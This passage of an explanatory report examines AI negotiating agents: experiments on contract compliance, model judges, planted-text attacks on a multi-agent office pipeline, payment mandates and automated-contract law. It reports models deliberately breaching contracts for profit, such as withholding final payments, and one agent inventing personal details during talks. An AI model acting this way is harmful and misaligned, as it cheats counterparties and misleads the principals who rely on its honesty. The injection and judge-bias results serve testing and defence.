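The comparison favors the rule because its results are the best reliable contracts from many runs in which Sajja and colleagues varied the no-deal values, whereas each result for the models is an average of three negotiations. The researchers also didn't test the rule against a language model. The experiment shows that a simple method could reach good contracts, but not that a firm should replace its agent with such a method.

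### Who keeps to the contract?

To test compliance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts with varying clauses and chances of success. The models carried these out against three programs. One always complies, one complies until the other side breaks the contract, and one never pays or delivers anything. Including games between the programs themselves, there were 4,860 games. The models were simply told to maximise their utility, and the two sides couldn't communicate or renegotiate.

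The table shows results against the program that complies until the other side breaks the contract. The last row for each role shows that program's results when it takes the model's place.

| Role | Agent | Average gain over no deal | Gain without the profits of breach | Broke the contract first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | $147.1 | $138.6 | 27.2% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $155.8 | $142.1 | 44.4% |
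| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | $166.1 | $135.9 | 90.0% |
| Customer | Complying program | $143.8 | $143.8 | 0.0% |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | $53.9 | $41.1 | 41.7% |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $40.7 | $39.5 | 16.1% |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | $54.7 | $44.9 | 28.9% |
| Caterer | Complying program | $49.0 | $49.0 | 2.8% |

Five of the six model results beat the complying program on total gain, but none does once we remove profits from breach. GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, then withheld the last payment. The program's own 2.8% as a caterer comes from bad luck with supplies.

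How hard a contract was to keep didn't explain why the models broke it. In the versions with uncertain supplies, breaches were about as common when the chance of success was 95% as when it was 55%, and extra clauses made little difference. Sajja and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the breaches by cause, using the models' written reasoning. It classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. Gemini's breaches as a caterer were mostly planning failures, such as running out of ingredients, while 89.3% of Opus 5's breaches in that role were deliberate. In one game, Opus 5 delivered everything until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. These percentages depend on one model's reading, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

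Some agents broke the contract more often when the same problem was presented in a different setting with larger sums, though this should have mattered less than it did. Sajja and colleagues retold one version of the catering task as a hotel-cleaning contract with all sums multiplied by 100, and as an AI-hosting contract with sums multiplied by 1,000, leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. Averaged over both roles and all opponents, Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32.0% of the catering games, 43.8% of the cleaning games and 56.7% of the hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58.0% in catering to 70.2% in hosting, while Gemini's barely changed. We can't tell whether the story or the larger sums caused the difference, but a firm shouldn't assume that an agent that honours small contracts will honour large ones.

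The models were better at protecting themselves. They nearly always stopped performing when matched with the program that never pays or delivers, although not always at once. As a caterer, Opus 5 lost an average of $19.6 before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. A caterer can avoid any loss by waiting for the first payment, which is due before the first delivery.

Prompting greatly reduced breaches. Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract unless the other side did, or warned them that a breach might lose them future contracts. The breach rate fell from between 16% and 90%, depending on the model and role, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Customers' gains then fell towards those of the complying program, while caterers' gains fell well below the program's.

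The program is at least as honest as the caterers and earns more, so honesty alone doesn't explain the caterers' loss. To keep a promise under uncertainty, a caterer has to decide how much spare stock to buy, and the models seem to do this badly. Telling them to plan ahead and consider several outcomes didn't help significantly. A caterer could instead let a program like ContractSim's choose the orders and leave the conversation to the language model.

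### Is a profitable breach rational?

A party may gain by breaking a one-off contract if nobody punishes the breach. The breach is then individually rational, meaning it is the best choice for that party alone. The agents also had instructions to maximise utility, and in a narrow sense they followed them.

Sajja and colleagues contrast this with collective rationality, where both parties do better if both commit to the contract than if neither does, since nobody would cook for a customer who was certain not to pay. They then ask when complying is also best for each party alone, and give two answers.

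The first answer is repetition. Suppose the parties will sign one contract after another, and a single breach ends the relationship. Let R be a party's gain when both comply, T its gain when it breaches and the other complies, and P its gain when neither complies. Let δ be the weight of the next contract relative to the current one. Complying is at least as good as breaching if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

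P is zero, because neither side does anything. If we take the complying program's $144 as R and GPT-5.6 Sol's $166 as T, the threshold is roughly 22/166, or 13%. If the only reason to discount the future is that there may be no further contract, breaching pays only when the chance of another one is below about 13%. An agent that withholds the last payment from a regular supplier is therefore probably serving its principal badly.

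The argument assumes that both sides can see every breach. In ContractSim, the customer sees that a delivery is short but not whether the caterer was unlucky or careless. A customer that always ends the relationship after a short delivery will sometimes punish a caterer that did everything right, which is another reason to agree on a rollover clause.

The second answer works even for a single contract. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, even when deviating later would benefit it. They call this resolute choice. If the other side can tell which plan an agent has chosen, an agent that plans to cheat will lose the contract, so the best plan is to comply as long as the other side does. AI agents may be unusually able to show their plans, since one agent could simulate another or look at its past conduct.

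However, as Sajja and colleagues acknowledge, this argument does not cover small, late breaches. One of their test contracts spreads $180 over six payments, and the last is only $6. A caterer that foresees losing $6 will still sign if it expects a larger profit from the rest. By the time the last payment is missed, it has delivered all the food, so it can't retaliate by withholding any. GPT-5.6 Sol commits this kind of breach when it skips the last payment, as it habitually does.

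A tester can look for such openings before anyone signs. For each week, the program can compare what a party would gain by stopping with what it would lose if the other side then stopped too. If the customer always gains by skipping the last payment, the caterer can ask for more of the money earlier, though the caterer then gains more by taking the money and not delivering. The tester should also recalculate the contract's value assuming the other side will breach whenever it would profit from doing so. The caterer's average profit of $49 is what it gets from a customer that complies as long as the caterer does, and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did that as the customer.

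### Which terms the test can read

All of these calculations rely on the translation from text to constraints. The translator produced complete terms for all 1,403 proposals the models made. Sajja and colleagues checked the 159 agreed contracts by hand and found no errors, although 159 correct translations are compatible with an error rate of almost 2%.

The contracts were easy to translate because the agents were instructed to state every price, quantity and payment explicitly and in whole numbers. The translator ignores any remedy outside the four clauses it supports. If a contract said that the caterer must refund $50 for each missed delivery, the simulation would value the contract as if that sentence weren't there. Some missing terms get default values, such as a limit of two units per dish when a rollover clause doesn't state one. Real contracts also contain terms like "reasonable efforts"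 or "fresh ingredients", and the test doesn't show how well a model would translate these.

A firm can reduce the risk by having the parties confirm the completed form along with the text. The translator should also list every sentence it couldn't turn into a constraint. If that list includes a penalty or a right to cancel, the computed value may be badly wrong.

A proposal can be translated completely and still be faulty. Of the 1,403 proposals, 160 exceeded the customer's budget, 45 contained inconsistent arithmetic, and five did both. Caterers made most of the faulty proposals, partly because only the customer knew the budget. No agreed contract exceeded the budget, but four contained inconsistent arithmetic.

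### Trying out plans for a network

Engineers use similar tests when agents negotiate over shared equipment. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), two agents divide the bandwidth and computing power of a simulated mobile network. One represents ordinary broadband, which tolerates delays of up to 50 milliseconds, and the other represents a critical service with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Before agreeing to a division, each agent tries it in a digital twin, a simulation of the network that predicts a range of possible delays.

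The experiment compares two ways of reading that prediction. The simple one takes the average delay. The cautious one uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average delay in the worst cases:

CVaR = E[L | L > q],

where L is the delay and q is a level that it very rarely exceeds. Suppose a plan gives a delay of 5 milliseconds in 99 cases out of 100 and 30 milliseconds in the other. The average is 5.25, well within the limit of 10, but the average over the worst 1% of cases is 30.

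In 200 simulated negotiations, the agents that relied on averages broke the critical service's limit 11 times, while the cautious agents never broke it. The cautious agents saved less energy, mostly between 2% and 15%, compared with 26% to 30% for the others. The language model took about 1.3 seconds per response, which is fast enough for planning but not for controlling individual transmissions.

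Unlike the other agents, the cautious ones also aimed for 80% of the permitted delay, raised their risk estimate when the predictions varied widely, and kept spare capacity. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. A conventional control program also adjusted the language model's proposals, so the model wasn't solely responsible for the safety record. Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, far too high for a service that needs near-perfect reliability. The agents that used averages breached a 10-millisecond limit 11 times, which should have been almost impossible if the critical service's 99.999th-percentile delay was 7.4 milliseconds, as the paper reports.

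The idea still applies to commercial contracts, because ContractSim's utilities are averages too. Suppose one contract earns a caterer $30 for certain, and another earns $50 nine times out of ten and loses $150 otherwise. Both earn $30 on average, but the second could bankrupt a small firm. A principal that can't absorb a large loss should ask for the average of the worst outcomes as well as the overall average.

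A simulation can also be wrong about the world. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, study a network in which agents may propose a plan only if the digital twin predicts that at most 10% of delays will exceed the limit. They prove that errors in the twin can raise the true rate of violations by at most

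√(ε/2),

where ε measures how far the twin's predictions diverge from the network's real behaviour (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Relying on an unrepresentative selection of past cases adds a similar term. If ε is 0.02, the twin's errors can add up to 10 percentage points, enough to double a 10% violation rate.

In a check against simulated traffic, all 301 measurements fell below the limit predicted by the twin's formula, which was typically about eight times the measured rate of violations. A twin this cautious rarely approves a bad plan but will reject many good ones. These measurements used a fixed decision rule in place of a language model, so they test the simulation and not the agents' negotiating.

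ContractSim's program has the true odds of every price and loss, but a real caterer has to estimate them, and small errors add up over a long contract. If a caterer estimates that it can deliver in 99% of weeks, it expects to complete a five-week contract about 95% of the time, which just meets the threshold. If the true figure is 97%, it will complete the contract only about 86% of the time. A firm should therefore rerun the test with more pessimistic odds before it signs, especially with a supplier that has a short record.

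## Can another AI model or a person judge the proposal?

Suppose a supplier promises to make "reasonable efforts" to deliver 300 filters before Christmas. A simulation can't estimate the chance of on-time delivery until somebody decides what those efforts include. The buyer's instructions mention only a preferred date, but it may have meant that late filters would be useless. A price that passes every check may still damage the buyer's relationship with a supplier it will need next year. Fixed rules handle such matters badly, so a person or an AI model has to read the proposal and judge it.

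### How a model judges a deal

A model judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output using a question or a list of criteria (a rubric). It may receive only the final terms, or also the whole conversation and the principal's instructions. Its verdict can be a pass or a flag, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two candidates.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) uses a judge of the last kind. The model Gemma 3 read pairs of negotiations in random order and picked the one it considered better for the buyer, based on the outcome, the budget and the product's features. It preferred the paper's own agent to the formula-driven buyer of Xia and colleagues in 71.3% of comparisons in one type of market and 94.4% in another. These percentages don't show whether the judge was responding to better prices or to better conversation.

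Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who each approve 90% of deals will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two reviewers actually agree on 91% of the deals, κ is 0.5.

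On negotiation transcripts, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that agreement is sometimes low. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), human annotators reached a κ of only 0.344 on how satisfied the parties were, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. The annotators agreed more on whether the parties had reached a consensus (0.529) and on the risk of litigation (0.613), and the models' agreement with them was similar. When GPT-4.1 labelled bargaining strategies for *LLM Rationalis?*, its average agreement with people was 0.62, compared with 0.67 among the people.

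*Everyone is unique* (2026), which trains an agent to negotiate with debtors, reports that nearly 73% of its judge's scores fell within a standard deviation of the human scores. If that standard deviation measures how much scores vary between dialogues, the test is very easy, because a judge that gave every dialogue the average score would pass it about two-thirds of the time.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier research that, in subjective domains, well-prompted judges agree with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agree with each other. But people who read a transcript can't see the surplus that the parties missed. In the car experiment, readers would probably have preferred the agents with the negotiation template, even though those agents' deals were no better. A judge that shared this preference would have looked well validated.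 A better test would compare the judge's verdicts with the computed surplus in negotiations where the tester wrote both sides' values. Getting the same verdicts on repeated runs doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

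### Judging business decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) compared a model judge with experts on 413 business problems from finance, marketing, product and general management. Two experts independently graded the answers from six AI models. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against a checklist written by the problem's author, and ranked the answers. The model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then filled in the same forms.

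The experts agreed only modestly with one another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.34 and 0.43 for pairs of experts. It was higher, at 0.47 to 0.51, between the model and an individual expert. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the model's more extreme scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's τ uses only the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. Noisy scores correlate better with consistent scores than with other noisy scores, so the model may agree more with each expert simply because it is more consistent than a single expert is.

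The judge's more extreme scores do matter if a firm sets a pass mark. The experts' average scores for the best and worst of the six AI models were 1.10 points apart, while the judge's were 1.82 apart. The judge credited the worst model with 27.2% of the checklist, while the experts credited it with 37.8%. A firm that used the judge to block every proposal below a fixed score would block more weak proposals than its experts would, so it should set the pass mark using cases its experts have graded.

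### What a good explanation does to the verdict

A negotiating agent usually explains why its principal should accept the deal. Nobody seems to have tested how such explanations affect judges of negotiated deals, but there is good evidence from questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 model judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The judges rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct".

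| Explanation attached | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from skill with two quantities:

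- discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(C)
- decision criterion: c = ½ (z(W) + z(C))

Here W and C are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right from wrong answers about as well as before, but accepted answers more readily.

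Whether this leniency is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Given 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones, a judge with these error rates would reject about 11 good ones instead of 21, but pass 7 bad ones instead of 6. That would be worthwhile for cheap purchases, but not if a bad contract could ruin the firm.

The content of the explanation mattered more than its rhetoric. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the arguments were did not correlate with how much they reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Judges may resist obvious tricks but still be persuaded by an ordinary, sensible-sounding reason, which may explain why *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more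 reassuring conclusion. It tested six judges on 11 types of bias and found that the strongest judges generally gave biased answers lower scores than clean ones.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem before reading the answer, helped only some of them. As a stronger precaution, a firm could hide the agent's argument for the deal and show the judge only the terms, the principal's instructions and facts from an independent source.

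Other precautions apply when a judge compares two contracts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison twice with the order reversed and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or asking a person. It also suggests limiting the longer text to 120% of the shorter one's length. Cutting a contract could remove the clause that matters, so it's better to rewrite both contracts in the same short form. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges change their standards from one pair of answers to the next, and that writing the rubric once, before any comparison, substantially reduces this.

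### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge is less useful the more it shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are faulty and the judge misses 20% of those. Then 2% of all proposals are faulty and get through. But if the judge would have made half of the agent's mistakes itself, it may miss all of that half and 20% of the rest. It then misses 60% of the faulty proposals, and 6% of all proposals are faulty and get through.

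When a judge and the model it grades make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges therefore overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

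Buying the judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. A panel has the same problem. If n judges have equally reliable votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Even a different kind of model may not bring independence, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that they tended to err in the same places.

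Choosing a different or more capable model as the judge can't prevent mistakes caused by wrong information that it shares with the agent. If the buyer's agent records the rival offer for the filters as 4.10 instead of 3.90, a price of 4.00 will look good both to the agent and to a judge that reads only its notes. The judge can catch the mistake if it also reads the rival supplier's quotation.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions for a real check on an agent's work. The verdict must come from something other than the component that produced the work. It must be binding. Each check must examine one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. And retries must be limited, so that when they run out, the system declines to answer and reports which check failed.

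A judge could compare the delivery clause with the buyer's original request, and a separate check could test the price. Limiting retries is useful because an agent that keeps rewording a rejected proposal may eventually find wording that the judge accepts.

A second copy of the negotiating model only nominally meets the first condition. Afoud and Wu admit that their judges shared the blind spots of the model that did the work, because they were the same model looking at the same evidence. They suggest using a stronger model as the judge, or asking the judge only narrow questions for which a program has supplied the evidence, such as whether a passage supports an answer.

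Their pilot study illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it. It used one small model and five questions that required several searches. Fixed checks rejected 24 results, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The judge of answers rejected three, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. Another judge rejected all five plans it checked because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. A judge of deals would be just as useless if it rejected every deal that didn't guarantee a supplier's future conduct.

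### A program and a model check the same decisions

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed program with a model judge more directly. In each of 48 invented office tasks, a user's request contains two mandatory requirements, mixed with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft. One agent reads the request and passes the requirements on. Two others each propose some of the settings, and a final agent merges their proposals into a decision.

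The first agent copies each requirement word for word from the request and restates it as a formula. A program discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, digitally signs the list so that later changes can be detected, and tests the final decision against each formula. An AI checker gets the same list and decision and returns a pass or a flag, but its verdict has no effect.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, an attacker planted text claiming that the user had revised a requirement or that it was only advisory, and 61 of the resulting decisions broke that requirement. The program caught 78.7% of them and the model checker caught 59.0%. On 28 decisions that met every requirement, the program's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model checker's, though with so few cases the true difference could be anywhere from 14 to 71 points.

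The program missed about a fifth of the violations because the first agent had recorded some requirements incorrectly. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list of requirements, no decision that broke one took effect. The agent had also recorded many preferences as mandatory (54 of 139 items). A negotiating agent that did this would reject good deals.

The experiment also shows that a judge can fail when it relies on corrupted information. In one condition without signatures, an intermediary rewrote a requirement before it reached the other agents. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, violating decisions took effect in 83.3% of runs whether or not a model checker had the power to stop them, because the checker also read the forged requirement. The signature stopped this attack completely, but it couldn't correct a list that was wrong from the start. Adding one hostile line to the request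 raised the rate of violating decisions under signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

These results carry over to bargaining when an agent has to respect a principal's limits. For example, a supplier might write that the buyer's head office has already approved a later delivery date, which is much like the planted text. The results don't show whether either check could recognise a bad price, since a deal can meet every requirement and still waste most of the surplus. Every requirement was a formula over whole numbers, which favours a program, and neither check had to interpret wording such as "reasonable efforts". The comparison of detection rates rests on one small model, because gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b made only 4 and 11 violating decisions of the relevant kind. Chen and colleagues didn't test a flagship model as the checker. One might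 close the gap, but there would still be little reason to use a model to compare numbers when a program can do it.

### What the people in Project Deal noticed

Project Deal suggests that principals are poor at noticing a bad price. Anthropic ran its employee marketplace four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two runs. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run, in which Opus represented everyone, led to real exchanges of goods, and participants didn't learn which run it was until after they had answered a survey.

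Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, although the items weren't necessarily the same.

The survey showed participants the results of all four runs without saying which model had represented them. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Both averages were close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), but deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also produce such an average. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

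Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence is suggestive, but the samples are small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred their Opus run, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and someone who wants to get rid of an old bike may not care much about $27.

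They were also judging finished deals, with no estimate of what each item could have sold for. A reviewer who knew that similar bikes sell for $65 might well have questioned the $38. So the experiment doesn't show that people would miss a bad deal if a program gave them the relevant comparison.

### What only a person may know

One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price may have been excellent, and the agent had correctly guessed his taste. Every check described so far could have passed the deal, because nobody had recorded that he owned the snowboard, but he would have rejected it immediately. The interviews that guided the agents lasted less than ten minutes. Another agent invented several details, including a recent move to a new home that it said had kept it busy. The employee it represented could have spotted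 this immediately, but a judge reading the conversation would have had no reason to doubt it.

In a firm, this kind of knowledge often concerns relationships. Suppose an agent negotiates the price of the filters down to 3.40 with a supplier that is short of cash. The price is well below the limit, and no other deal would leave both sides better off. But the purchasing manager knows that this supplier once opened its warehouse on a Sunday to keep the factory running, and that it may not do so again after a deal like this. She could have put a value on that favour before the talks, but no one asked her to.

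EuroExec provides some evidence that experienced people know things that models miss. For 33 of the problems, the expert who wrote the problem also wrote an answer, and other experts graded it without knowing that a person had written it. These answers met the study's standard for solving the problem 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, met it 56.9% of the time across all 413 problems. The gap probably overstates the experts' advantage, because each expert had also written the grading checklist, and had rewritten the problem or checklist until an AI answer failed it. But the human answers also came first in 74% of the direct rankings, which didn't depend on the checklist. The models did best at communication and similar qualities and worst at reasoning, so how well a model writes is a poor guide to how good its advice is.

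Writing a good answer is a different skill from judging one. The experts also disagreed with each other, so a single reviewer's verdict is uncertain. The correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.29 for general qualities but 0.52 for the checklist. A reviewer's answers to specific questions, such as "Do we already own one of these?" or "Would a two-week delay stop production?", will therefore probably be more reliable than a rating of the deal from 1 to 5.

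Careful review also takes a lot of time. The experts needed an average of about 50 minutes to grade each of six long answers. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a $100,000 contract, but far too much for an item sold at $12, the median price in Project Deal.

A firm can reduce the work of judging by writing fixed checks for the faults that judges catch repeatedly, as Afoud and Wu recommend. In their VReAct pilot, a judge prompted only one correction, to an answer that contained a placeholder instead of a result, and they later wrote a three-line rule that catches the same fault. A person's rejections can also become checks. Once the snowboarder has rejected his second board, the agent can keep a list of what he owns, and a program can check the next purchase against it.

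## What stands between an agent's agreement and its execution?

A check is useful only while someone can still stop the deal. In Project Deal, no agent asked its human for approval, so the snowboarder could object to his second board only after his agent had agreed to the deal.

Suppose the supplier's agent offers the 300 filters at 3.95 each. If all goes well, the deal passes through six stages.

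| Stage | What happens | How the buyer can still stop the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The supplier's agent offers 300 filters for 1,185 | Refuse or make a counteroffer |
| Check | The buyer's programs test the terms | Block the acceptance before it goes out |
| Authorisation | The buyer, or a rule the buyer set earlier, permits the purchase | Withhold permission |
| Binding acceptance | The buyer's agent accepts, which creates a contract | Get the supplier's consent, use a right to cancel, or find a legal ground such as mistake |
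| Payment | A bank or card company moves the money | Refuse to pay, though the buyer may still owe the money |
| Delivery | The filters arrive | Return filters that don't match the contract, but not filters that merely cost too much |

If the buyer backs out before its agent accepts, it loses only the deal, but if it backs out afterwards, it may owe the supplier damages. An agent that can write "we accept" in a chat may therefore bind the buyer before any check has run. The agent could be told to state in every message that its terms are subject to approval, but it may omit this. It's safer to let the agent only recommend a deal and have a separate program send the acceptance once the checks are complete.

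A principal can authorise each finished deal, or authorise a range of deals before the talks begin. Walmart authorises a range in advance for talks with some of its suppliers.

### Walmart sets its limits in advance

When Walmart's negotiating chatbot, made by Pactum, finishes talks with a supplier, the results go automatically into Walmart's own systems. The pilot covered suppliers of low-volume, niche products. Chain Store Age reported that Pactum's analysts begin by mapping a "value function" for the negotiations, which presumably records how much each possible term is worth to the buyer.

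*Procurement in the Age of Automation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023) gives the fullest account of the preparation. Managers and buyers choose the suppliers and decide which trade-offs they would accept, such as paying earlier in exchange for a discount, or promising 60 days' written notice instead of keeping the right to end the contract at any time. The buyer then leaves the negotiation to the chatbot, which presents the alternatives to a person at the supplier.

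Firms differ in whether a person also reviews the result. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while at Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. Pactum's product page, *Capture savings*, says that customers can set different limits by region, category or business unit, and that anything outside the limits goes to the customer's team. The page describes the product in general, so Walmart's settings may differ.

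The arrangement keeps the final terms within a range the buyer approved, but it can't show that the buyer chose the range well. If the value function overstates what early payment costs Walmart, the chatbot will repeat the error with every supplier.

The reported savings don't settle this either. Pactum said that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time and saved 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review reports savings of 7% to 10%. The two figures may cover different suppliers and years, and the 3% comes from the company that makes the software. Big companies had usually offered their small suppliers standard terms with no negotiation, which is an easy baseline to beat. A saving also measures only the buyer's gain, and it could be large even if another deal would have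 been better for both sides.

The 2023 account also describes a system with "deterministic outcomes", meaning it can't produce surprises. Its record is therefore weak evidence about language models that improvise their offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes Walmart's Pactum agents as built on language models, so the system may have changed since 2023. Pactum still listed Walmart as a customer in 2026.

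### What a signed mandate proves

When an agent buys something from a shop, the shop and the card company need to know that the customer authorised the purchase. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers paying for it. Both contain a code computed from the shop's signed list of goods and prices, so nobody can change the list unnoticed.

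AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a customer authorize a purchase in two ways. If the customer is present, they see the finished purchase on a trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, and sign it. If the customer will be absent, they sign a set of limits in advance, in an "open" mandate tied to the agent's own cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for it and presents both mandates. Three parties then check the documents, and each can stop the purchase.

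| Who checks | What they verify |
|---|---|
| Credential provider, which supplies the means of payment (and the card network, if there is one) | The Payment Mandate is genuine, and the payment meets any limits that the customer signed in advance |
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate is genuine, matches the list that the merchant signed, and meets any limits on the purchase |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment credential is meant for this purchase |

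Ordinary code has to perform all of these checks, even if a party uses a language model for other work.

Suppose the filter buyer signs limits of 300 filters and 1,200 in total. A purchase at 3.95 each passes every check, even though the rival supplier would have charged less. None of the three parties has to see the rival's quotation or compare offers. The mandates prove that the buyer authorised the purchase, but not that it was a good one.

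A signed mandate can also authorize something the customer didn't want. The shopping agent writes the mandates after working out what the customer wants, and AP2 doesn't cover how it does that. If the agent misreads the request and the customer signs without noticing, the merchant will enforce the mistaken limits. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in their office tasks, where a signature couldn't correct a list that was wrong from the start.

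In a dispute, the mandates and signed receipts show what the customer and each other party saw. That helps when an agent buys the wrong size, but not when the customer complains that the purchase was poor. American Express plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by registered agents' errors, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) notes that claims may fail when the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

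In late 2026 these systems are still mostly at the pilot stage. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for specifications it has yet to develop. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* reported that a new version of AP2 had added support for purchases made while the customer is absent. In July, *AP2*, a page by the software vendor Lumar, rated adoption as "early pilots".

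Competing schemes are at a similar stage. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). American Express published its own framework on 13 October, with no live integrations. Mastercard has completed a real purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on a customer's recorded instructions. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* also describes a pilot in Singapore that lets a business set what its agent may buy and how much it may spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. The coffee purchase shows that the system can complete a payment, but not how often it would stop a purchase that the customer didn't want.

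### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide to each article.

Under article 5 of the Model Law, a court may not reject a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 treats an automated system as a tool and attributes its actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding who that person is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. A firm that lets its agent accept offers should therefore assume that the agent's acceptance counts as the firm's own. The firm may have a claim against its software supplier, but the Model Law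 doesn't cover such claims.

Article 8, which is optional, gives some relief. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if two things are true:

- the agent's principal could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the principal did not expect it.

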